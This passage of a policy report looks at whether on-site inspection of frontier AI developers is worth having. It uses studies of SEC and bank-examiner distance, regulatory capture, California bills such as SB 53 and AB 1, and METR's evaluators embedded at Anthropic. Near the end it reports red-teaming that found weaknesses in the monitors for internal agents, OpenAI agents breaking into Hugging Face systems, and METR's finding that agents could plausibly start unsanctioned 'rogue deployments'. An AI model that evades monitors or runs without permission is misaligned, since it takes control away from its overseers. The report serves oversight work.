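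Wall Street has a dense cluster of large firms, but the OCC still kept its examiners inside the banks to avoid trips across town and Manhattan rents. An agency in San Francisco might do the same. Clustering would then save it little on daily visits, because its inspectors would already be working in the developers' offices.

### Distance from the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, is useful for studying the effects of distance because its main offices stayed in the same places for decades while thousands of companies operated both nearby and far away. *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) tested whether companies near an SEC office were less likely to misreport their accounts.

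They identified 331 companies that had announced corrections lowering their past income, following accounting irregularities, between January 1997 and June 2002. More than 11,000 other public companies served as the comparison. For each of 985 counties they calculated

misreporting deviation = county's share of restating companies − county's share of all public companies.

A county with 10% of the country's public companies and 12% of the restating ones would have a deviation of two percentage points. Kedia and Rajgopal tested whether the deviation varied with distance from the SEC's headquarters or the nearest of its five regional offices, controlling for factors such as the county's growth and the quality of state courts.

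Misreporting was less common near SEC offices. About half (49%) of the counties with the lowest deviations were within 100 km of an office, compared with 27% of the counties with the highest deviations.

Kedia and Rajgopal's results imply that being near an SEC office reduces the number of restating companies in a county by about a third. They estimate a reduction of 0.1 companies per county, and the average county has 0.34 restatements (331 ÷ 985). They write that distant counties were three and a half times more likely to have a restatement, but they get this figure by dividing the 0.1 per *county* by 0.028, the average number of restatements per *company*. Even a third may be too high, because the counties around New York and Washington have more companies than average, and 0.1 would be a smaller fraction of their restatements.

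If the SEC looks harder near its offices, it should uncover more misreporting there, so the lower count suggests that nearby companies really did behave better. But the comparison is between different places over the same few years, and those places differ in other ways. California had 17.6% of public companies and 19.8% of the restating ones, while New York had 9.3% and 7.5%. The period included the dot-com boom and crash, and the controls may not fully capture how much harder these hit technology companies.

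Kedia and Rajgopal suggest two reasons distance might matter. Companies near an SEC office may know more about what the SEC looks for, partly because their lawyers and accountants meet its staff or used to work there. The SEC may also prefer nearby cases because they cost less to investigate. They found only weak support for this preference. Among counties with restatements, being within 100 km of an SEC office raised the chance of an enforcement action by 3.8% of its average level. Press coverage of a restatement also made enforcement more likely.

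*It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* (2017), a study of illegal insider trading, found that after the SEC closed its offices in Houston and Seattle, insider trading rose at the companies that had been nearest to them, compared with similar companies elsewhere. The study uses only cases that the SEC caught, so weaker policing alone should have made the number fall. Institutional Investor's *Insider Traders Less Likely to Get Caught If SEC Is Far Away* reports that each additional 100 km from the SEC lowered a company's chance of being investigated by 6%. Two closures are limited evidence for a general rule, because other events in Houston or Seattle at the time could have affected the result.

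Companies can also choose how close they are to regulators. Calluzzo, Wang and Wu (2015) found in *Catch Me If You Can* that companies that may have been committing fraud were more likely to move their headquarters to places where the regional SEC office scrutinised local firms less intensely. Some of the link between distance and misconduct may therefore come from dishonest companies moving away. A rule that relied heavily on inspectors being near AI developers' offices could also give a developer with something to hide a reason to move.

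### When bank regulators close their offices

Bank supervision offers better tests because two banks on the same street can have different regulators. The OCC supervises national banks, while either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises each state-chartered bank. When one regulator closes a field office, its banks end up farther from their examiners, while neighbouring banks under other regulators do not. Both groups face the same local economy, so if their behaviour diverges after the closure, the closure is a likely cause.

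Gopalan, Kalda and Manela used three decades of the OCC's internal telephone directories to trace its field offices in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2017). Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage used annual reports and archived websites to find closures by all three regulators in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (2024).

| | Gopalan and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
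|---|---|---|
| Closures | OCC field offices, 1984–2014 | 11 offices of three regulators, 2002–13 |
| Comparison | Other banks in the same metropolitan area at the same time | 278 affected and 140 unaffected banks in the same counties |
| Main changes | Capital ratios 2–4% lower; dividends 10% higher | Lending 6–10% higher; a measure of safety from insolvency 19–32% worse |
| Bank failures | More, after two to three years | More in the 2008–09 crisis |

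The changes in capital are modest. By the most widely quoted estimate, a bank's capital would fall from 8% of its assets to about 7.7%. Gopalan and colleagues also found three to five extra failures for every 10,000 bank-quarters (a bank-quarter is one bank observed for three months). The drop in capital took about a year to appear and lasted more than four years.

Both teams checked whether regulators had closed offices because the local banks were in trouble, which would have undermined these results. They found that closures mostly followed a fall in work at a larger neighbouring office, which then absorbed the smaller one. Gopalan and colleagues found no change at nearby state-chartered banks, which the OCC does not supervise, and the opposite change when the OCC opened an office. Of the 160 comparisons Lim and colleagues made of trends before the closures, seven showed a difference at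 the 5% significance level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

When an office closes, it is harder to separate the effect of distance from the effects of other changes. Experienced examiners may leave, and their replacements have to learn about banks they have never visited. Lim and colleagues describe how, in 1983, a regulator of savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its examiners quit. The institutions then took more risk, but either the loss of staff or the extra distance could explain this.

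More direct tests of distance give mixed results. Lim and colleagues found riskier behaviour where the new office was much further away. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), a summary of the OCC study on CLS Blue Sky Blog, also describes stronger effects where driving time increased. But in the regressions that Gopalan and colleagues presented that year, extra driving time had no significant effect across all banks combined, and a clear effect in only one size group, which made up about 7% of the observations.

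Visits do seem to produce information. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) finds that banks revise their financial statements more often after an on-site examination, though this may be partly because supervisors visit troubled banks more often. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) finds that examiners' ratings contain information missing from public data, and that on-site work and proximity both make the ratings more informative.

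The best evidence on distance comes from small banks, which are the banks least like frontier developers. Lim and colleagues studied only banks with less than $1 billion in assets, partly because these have travelling examiners, who spend about half their time on the road. Larger banks may have examiners who work on site, and closing a field office would not move those examiners farther away.

Evidence on very large banks points the other way. In late 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of about 130 of the European Union's most significant banks from national authorities. Lim and colleagues review studies that found these banks then reduced their lending and borrowing relative to banks that stayed under national supervision. A central regulator may have been further away, but it could compare large banks across countries, and banks could less easily play it off against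 other regulators.

Supervisors' attention may matter more than distance for such firms. Lim and colleagues also cite a comparison of the five largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with banks of similar size that fell outside the top five in other districts. The top-five banks, which probably got more of their supervisors' time, took less risk.

### Working remotely in the pandemic

In March 2020 many regulators had to find out how much they could do without site visits. NRC resident inspectors did much of their work from home, following plant data and meetings remotely, and went in for checks that had to be done in person. They already knew the plant and its staff, and most could drive there quickly if something went wrong. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how well an inspector in Washington who didn't know the plant would have done.

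The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects drug factories in the United States and abroad, had a harder time. It postponed most foreign inspections and routine domestic ones, and relied more on companies' records, other countries' inspectors and checks at the border. In 2021 it set out a procedure for remote evaluations using live video and shared screens, but it did not count the evaluations as inspections.

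Neither agency had a good comparison group, because travel stopped almost everywhere at once. Fewer recorded violations could mean that remote inspectors missed problems or that they examined fewer sites. The split between remote and on-site work is more informative. Documents, data and meetings moved online quickly, but officials still wanted to see equipment and production lines in person. Most of the evidence in an AI developer's office is the kind that moved online.

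However, local supervisors may still be needed even as technology improves. Gopalan and colleagues found that closing offices had consistent effects throughout their sample, which began before the web existed and ended when banks did most of their reporting electronically.

### How closeness can soften oversight

GAO lists several routes to regulatory capture. Regulators depend on firms for information, firms hire regulators' staff, some agencies rely on fees from the firms they oversee, and politicians apply pressure. It also describes cultural capture, in which officials come to share the values of the people they deal with and avoid decisions that would damage the relationship. Stationing inspectors permanently inside a firm probably makes cultural capture more likely, and so does having them live in a city where most of their friends work in the industry they inspect.

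In the closure studies, banks became riskier once their examiners were further away, so the benefits of closeness outweighed the harm from capture on average. But a small-town bank has little to offer an examiner. GAO notes that banking regulators may be especially vulnerable to capture because large, profitable banks can offer regulators' staff attractive jobs. AI developers can also offer such jobs.

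Lim and colleagues cite research on banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. The state examiners were more lenient, apparently because they worried more about the local economy. California officials could feel similar pressure over AI companies that fill San Francisco's offices and employ its residents.

GAO looked at how well the OCC protected its large-bank supervision from capture. Its auditors read policies, studied the files of three examinations and interviewed 69 staff. They found that examiners did not have to record the internal discussions or conversations with banks that led to important decisions, and had to delete drafts of key documents. The OCC had no policy of checking its conflict-of-interest data when it assigned staff to an examination. It judged its overall risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated, and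 did not consider staff movement to and from the industry.

These gaps would make capture hard to spot, though GAO did not identify an examiner who had favoured a bank. The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three.

The OCC already had some protections. It moved each large bank's lead examiner to a different bank every five years and had other staff review findings before the bank received them, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019). In 2024, however, GAO found that the FDIC still had no regular rotation for the case managers of large banks, who could stay with the same firm for years, as American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports.

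Clustering makes it easier to rotate inspectors between companies. An NRC resident inspector can usually stay at one plant for up to seven years, and taking the next posting often means moving house. An inspector of AI developers could switch from OpenAI to Anthropic without moving. But the inspector would also keep the same friends and likely future employers, so rotation within San Francisco would weaken ties to one company but not to the industry.

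Cooling-off periods limit the jobs that officials can take after leaving an agency. They are especially useful when potential employers are nearby, but GAO warns that too many career restrictions shrink the pool of people willing to work for the regulator. With so few qualified AI auditors, a long cooling-off period could leave an agency short of staff.

Moving examiners off site reduces their daily contact with banks, but Gopalan and colleagues conclude that using distance to prevent capture can have significant drawbacks. Some other protections have smaller drawbacks and work at any distance. An agency can record its contacts with firms and disagreements among its staff, and have colleagues with no ties to the firm review important findings. An AI regulator could do all of this and still keep its inspectors close to the developers.

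### What carries over to AI developers

The SEC studies probably apply least to AI. The SEC had to choose among thousands of companies, many of which knew little about its methods, so travel costs could affect which cases it opened. An AI regulator would watch perhaps five or ten companies, all of which would know it was watching, and it would not need to skip any of them to save on travel costs.

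The bank studies are more relevant, because they concern information that examiners pick up in person and that standard reports leave out. Such information may matter even more for AI, because there is no accepted measure of how safe a model is, whereas bank supervisors have capital ratios and nuclear inspectors have estimates of the chance of core damage. AI inspectors would have to rely more on judgement and on asking engineers what worries them.

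The sizes of the bank effects transfer less well to AI. In Lim and colleagues' sample, the average affected bank was about 96 km from its regulator's office before the closure, while Washington is about 3,900 km from San Francisco. Nobody can estimate the effect of that distance from banks whose examiners had a longer drive, particularly when an agency could send resident inspectors or a dedicated team instead.

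Comparisons across industries also suggest that other factors matter more than location. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security regimes, including ones for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, and identifies four elements that successful regimes need: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. It also sketches three compliance regimes for AI. Only the strictest, which a government agency would enforce, includes in-person inspections. The other two rely on outside auditors, vulnerability scans and incident reports.

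An agency unsure whether it needs people on site might run a trial, supervising some developers remotely and others in person. The bank results suggest that a short trial could miss problems. Banks took about a year to reduce their capital after an office closed, and the extra failures came a year or two after that. Six months of remote supervision without apparent problems would therefore be weak evidence that an AI developer was behaving as well as before.

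## Which governments can enter, and where their powers stop

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter the companies they oversee. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, does not yet have an equivalent right over AI developers. A government's power of entry also ends at its border, so clustering helps the host government much more than any other. Other governments have to rely on documents, remote access to models, conditions for selling in their markets, or the company's consent.

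### What California can demand today

California's main law on frontier AI relies on documents that developers must publish or submit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its definition of a developer does not mention location. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

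California's attorney general can sue a company that violates SB 53, but the law gives no official the right to enter an office, question staff or test an unreleased model. The state therefore mostly sees what developers write about themselves.

Investigators have stronger tools under general law. California's attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses when looking into a suspected breach, and SB 53 makes more evidence available. A company that redacts a published safety document must keep the full version for five years, and it may not punish staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general. California can generally compel testimony only from people who live in the state. To compel a witness in Seattle or London, it would need an order from a court there. Having so many engineers in the Bay Area therefore helps California investigate even without on-site inspections.

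San Francisco has the densest cluster of frontier developers, but it could not set up its own inspectorate to check how they manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that deals specifically with frontier developers' management of that risk.

In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes AB 1405 as setting minimum standards for audits that other state laws call for. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not itself require audits.

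SB 813 has a similar gap. California will soon have approved auditors, called verification organisations. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes how the state will select and regulate them but mentions no duty on developers to let them in. An early version of the bill gave companies a reason to volunteer, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care if the model injured someone. Lawmakers removed that presumption from the bill.

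In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom then told officials to publish the application rules for verification organisations by May 2027. He also asked them whether the state should close the gap by making large developers embed such organisations "onsite in their labs" for periodic audits. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations that followed two months later call for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, and for state authority to shut a model down in an emergency.

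### What AB 1 would add

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would place outsiders inside AI companies. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes it as a stronger version of SB 53. The table compares the two, using details from her summary, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text.

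| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing operations that make a model "frontier" | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Test for a "large" developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
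| Outside evaluators | Developer discloses how far it used them | State assigns embedded evaluators to large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | State can suspend a model's training, use or release |

The bill responds partly to a weakness in SB 53's definitions. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bauer-Kahan writes that it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. An evaluator inside a company could learn of an incident without waiting for the company to classify it.

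Clustering would make AB 1 easier to carry out. Most of the largest developers' offices are within a few hours' drive of Sacramento, the state capital, so the state could easily rotate evaluators between them. Having the state assign evaluators also prevents a company from shopping for a lenient one, though this would work just as well if the companies were far apart.

The evaluators' usefulness will depend on how their access rights are worded. A right to use a developer's internal systems would let them read computing logs from any state, but a right to enter its California premises would not give them physical access to many of the chips, because the largest data centres are elsewhere.

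Mowshowitz reports that California's attorney general is formally sponsoring AB 1, which happens with only a handful of bills a year, so the bill's supporters have reason for optimism. But state legislatures have dropped mandatory outside evaluation from AI bills before. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that lawmakers added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's first draft also included it, but the signed law does not.

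Even with a clear right of entry, officials would need a warrant to inspect a company that refused them. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a federal workplace inspector needed one to search a business against its owner's wishes. These warrants are fairly easy to get, because a judge can approve a surprise visit under a neutral inspection plan without evidence of wrongdoing. The court exempts a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four, including gun dealing and mining, and refused to add hotels. AI developers probably would not qualify for the exemption soon.

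Nuclear regulators face less of this problem because a plant needs a licence, and its owner must accept inspection to hold one. California does not license AI developers, so a developer could argue that an evaluator assigned by the state is a government agent whose permanent access amounts to a search without a warrant. A court might reject that argument, but AB 1 would be legally safer if it let companies quickly challenge particular demands before a judge.

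### Data centres in other states

Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic's San Francisco office found that a large block of chip time at the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana matched no declared training run. California could order Anthropic to hand over the records of those jobs, even if they were stored in Indiana, because Anthropic is based in California and controls them. But it could not send an official into the data centre, because Amazon owns the site and a California warrant has no force in Indiana.

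An emergency order would reach further than an inspection. If AB 1 passed and California ordered Anthropic to suspend a training run, engineers in San Francisco could stop it from their desks. California would find it harder to check that the chips had stopped, or that nobody had restarted the job under another name.

Another California bill, SB 27, would make this problem worse. Newsweek reports that the bill would require developers to publish independently verified monthly accounts of how they divide their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. It would also let the state limit how much compute goes to frontier research. These rules would apply to California companies whose largest known data centres are all in other states. A verifier in San Francisco could compare the monthly account with internal logs, but would need access to the hardware, or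 trustworthy measurements from it, to detect chips missing from the logs.

California has influenced how companies operate in other states by setting conditions on what they can sell in California. It bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and relies on accredited certifiers to check the farms, nearly all of which are in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California could similarly allow a developer to sell its models in the state only if an accredited auditor had inspected the data centres that trained them. A developer that rents its chips would need the provider to agree to the inspection, and could write that into the rental contract.

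The comparison is weaker for models that a developer uses only internally, because California would have no sale to attach the condition to. It could instead regulate the decisions that staff make in San Francisco, and bar them from starting a large training run at a site that auditors cannot enter. Clustering would matter legally in that case, because the people giving the instructions would be in the state even if the chips were elsewhere.

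### New York, Illinois and Washington

A state can require audits without hosting any developers. Illinois has none of the main offices listed earlier, yet StateScoop reports that its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law makes the developers arrange the audits, so state officials do not have to travel. Auditors may still find it convenient that the companies are close together, which could reduce the cost of complying with the law.

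New York took a lighter approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025. CSIS finds that the act leaves outside evaluation optional, as SB 53 does, and asks developers to disclose whether they used it. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. New York put its AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of examining banks and insurers. That may help, but the frontier developers' main offices are on the other side of the country.

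California's inspection powers stop at its border, but Congress could authorise one federal agency to enter both an office in San Francisco and a data centre in Indiana. The clustering of developers would reduce that agency's travel but would not expand its legal authority.

So far the US government has mostly relied on developers' consent. CSIS reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. A presidential order in June 2026 set up another voluntary framework for early access. That same month, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It could restrict a model very quickly even though it had no general right to inspect the developer.

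Federal officials can also compel a company to provide evidence without visiting it. In October 2026, as CBS News reported, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC can demand records, written answers and sworn testimony from a company anywhere in the country, and can ask a federal court to enforce the demand, so the distance between Washington and San Francisco makes almost no difference.

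A subpoena is slower than a visit and easier for the company to prepare for. Lawyers negotiate its scope, staff search for the documents, and the company decides which ones match the request. The FTC has to know roughly what to ask for, while an inspector in the office may notice something nobody thought to request. But a subpoena can compel testimony under oath, and a witness who lies risks prison. An agency could sensibly use both, subpoenaing records first and then sending inspectors to ask about the gaps.

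Congress could also remove most of the advantage that clustering gives California. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The override would last three years from enactment. Newsweek notes that nobody has formally introduced the draft, and that it could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. If it passed in that form, AB 1's evaluators could lose their legal basis. General state laws, such as those on fraud and subpoenas, would probably still apply because they do not single out AI.

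The effect on inspections would depend on what federal powers came with the override. An agency with rights of entry in every state could follow a training run from office to data centre more easily than California could. If Congress removed the state rules without creating such an agency, no government would have a standing right to inspect the companies, even though they might be a few minutes' walk apart. The Trump administration is also working against state rules without new legislation. According to CSIS, a December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

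### Governments abroad

The European Union has strong powers over foreign developers' models but very little power to enter their offices. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can test the model through a software interface or ask for the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the company to withdraw the model from the European market.

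None of these powers over models involves visiting premises. But when a developer builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office has the powers of a product-safety authority over that product. These powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises, though the AI Act also allows officials to inspect remotely. EU officials could use them in Dublin or Munich, but not in San Francisco.

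Inspectors might not find much in those offices, because Anthropic's Zurich research office and Google DeepMind's London headquarters are outside the EU. Of the developers listed earlier, only Mistral, in Paris, has its main office in the EU. The EU's leverage over the rest comes from its large market, so that leverage would be about as strong if their offices were scattered across ten American cities.

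Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but it set up its AI Security Institute without statutory powers, and the institute has tested models by agreement with the developers. Other British regulators can enter offices for narrower purposes. The data protection regulator, for example, can serve a notice requiring a company to let the regulator's staff into named premises to observe how the company processes personal data. Parliament could write a similar power for AI safety, which would reach a large part of the Gemini team but not the Google staff in Mountain View.

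China's 2018 rules on internet security explicitly allow police to enter companies' offices and machine rooms, copy records and run remote tests. Its 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Chinese developers are spread over several cities, but the national authorities' powers apply in all of them, so the distance only adds travel time. These powers are little use against OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models in China and so have no sales there to lose.

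A host government could help the others by sharing what it finds. SB 53, as published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, allows California to pass developers' reports to the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but it does not mention foreign governments. If California or Washington placed inspectors inside the companies and shared their findings with regulators in Brussels, those regulators could benefit from the cluster without a right to enter it. They would have to trust the American inspectors, and an American government might withhold findings that embarrassed its own companies.

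### Would strict inspection drive developers away?

Companies sometimes warn that strict rules will make them leave. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the federal government could stop them, and probably would. A developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property to escape American control. Moving advanced chips abroad counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them, and the president can tighten export rules without asking Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president block transactions with foreign parties in response to an unusual threat from abroad.

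It would be almost impossible for a frontier developer to leave the United States in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. The developer would also need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. Leaving the chips behind would not help much, because the big cloud providers have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and the US government could press chip makers and banks to refuse the company's business. Redwood Research concludes that developers cannot credibly threaten to leave as a way of bargaining against regulation.

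The argument is strongest for chips and less certain for model weights, which a company can copy over a network. Congress excluded "informational materials" from the president's emergency economic powers, and judges relied on that exclusion in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could claim that the exclusion covers weights too, though the government might respond with separate export controls, and the developer would still need somewhere to run the weights.

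Developers such as Anthropic have already expanded abroad without a backlash, though Redwood Research also expects one against gradual moves. A company that cannot move its data centres could still hire its next safety team in London or Zurich. American officials could demand that team's records from headquarters, but they could not enter its office without the host country's permission. Strict inspection in San Francisco might therefore disperse the people inspectors want to interview, even if no developer left the United States.

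Moves between US states are much easier. No export control applies between California and Texas, and the emergency powers that Redwood Research describes concern foreign transactions. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2024. Tesla made the same move in 2021 but opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto two years later. A company can change its registered address while many of the engineers an inspector would want to meet stay in California.

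The cost of inspections alone would rarely justify moving those people. If relocating an employee cost $100,000, an invented but plausible figure, moving 500 researchers would cost $50 million. That would pay for fifty audits at $1 million each, roughly the low end of the earlier estimate for a moderately thorough audit. Some researchers would also refuse to move and could join a nearby rival. Orders to suspend training, or caps on research computing, could cost a developer far more than inspections, so it would have more reason to move to avoid SB 27 than to avoid a law that only let evaluators in.

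Whether a developer could avoid a law by moving depends on how the law defines the companies it covers. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a state AI safety commission. The measure covered only large companies that do substantial AI research and development in California, so a developer could have escaped it by moving its researchers to Nevada. SB 53's coverage depends on how much compute was used to train a model, so moving would not by itself end the duties of a developer that still did business in California.

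Under a definition like SB 53's, a developer that moved its offices and staff to Texas would still have to file reports, but California would lose physical access. The state could still require an audit as a condition of doing business in California. It could no longer get a warrant from a local judge, send an evaluator over from Sacramento, or easily compel the engineers to testify.

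## The first outside evaluators stationed inside AI companies

No US law yet requires AI developers to host outside evaluators, but Anthropic has let some in voluntarily. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR is in Berkeley, about 15 km from Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

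### What METR may see and publish

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended (alignment). They would look at the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

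Inside access probably helps evaluators most when they study training. They can query a finished model from anywhere, but the training process consists of code, data and staff decisions, and can change from week to week.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants outsiders to see information it won't publish. Some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators read it in private, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

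Six METR evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. METR could therefore publish a finding that embarrassed Anthropic and still have to withhold the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

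Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models, to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may find the last condition the hardest to meet, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell services built on Anthropic's Claude models.

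### What the evaluators have found

METR had worked inside AI companies before, on a smaller scale. The table draws on METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, and on accounts of the individual projects. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Project in 2026 | Length or dates | Evaluators | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | METR | Internal models and non-public information |
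| Red-teaming at Anthropic | Three weeks, published in March | One person from METR | Part of the systems that monitor internal AI agents |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Internal records and about 15 interviews |
| Red-teaming at OpenAI | Three weeks, published in October | One person each from METR and Redwood Research | The system that monitors internal agents for misaligned behaviour |
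| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | Announced in October, continuing | Six people from METR | Internal tools and systems |

Both red-teaming projects found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems. Each took one or two people three weeks, which suggests that evaluators with good access can do useful work on a short visit, without being stationed at the company permanently.

The most detailed result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing part of the research. If models speed up building their successors, a developer could make progress faster than outsiders can check it.

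About nine of the eleven weeks of work came before the October announcement, so the assessment is better evidence about METR's earlier access than about the new arrangement. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models.

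Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR based this estimate on an index of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

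METR guessed, with much less certainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR also found a difference between Anthropic's public and internal statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

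This is good evidence that outsiders with private access learn things they could not learn from published reports. It only weakly supports sending them to the company's offices, because METR found the difference by reading a document that Anthropic could have shown to an evaluator in any city.

METR still judged Anthropic independently after gaining access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

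Readers cannot easily check these judgements, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

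### Other companies and the White House accord

OpenAI, Google and Meta have also given outsiders temporary access to internal models. In the four-company pilot, METR had access to each company's most capable internal model, the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. It wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments very hard to stop, but METR expected them to gain those means within months.

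The pilot relied mostly on model access and on information the companies supplied. METR could also draw on its red-teaming at Anthropic, and hoped to arrange similar projects elsewhere. It could therefore assess four companies with embedded work at only one, though it knew less about how well monitoring at the other three would withstand a determined attack.

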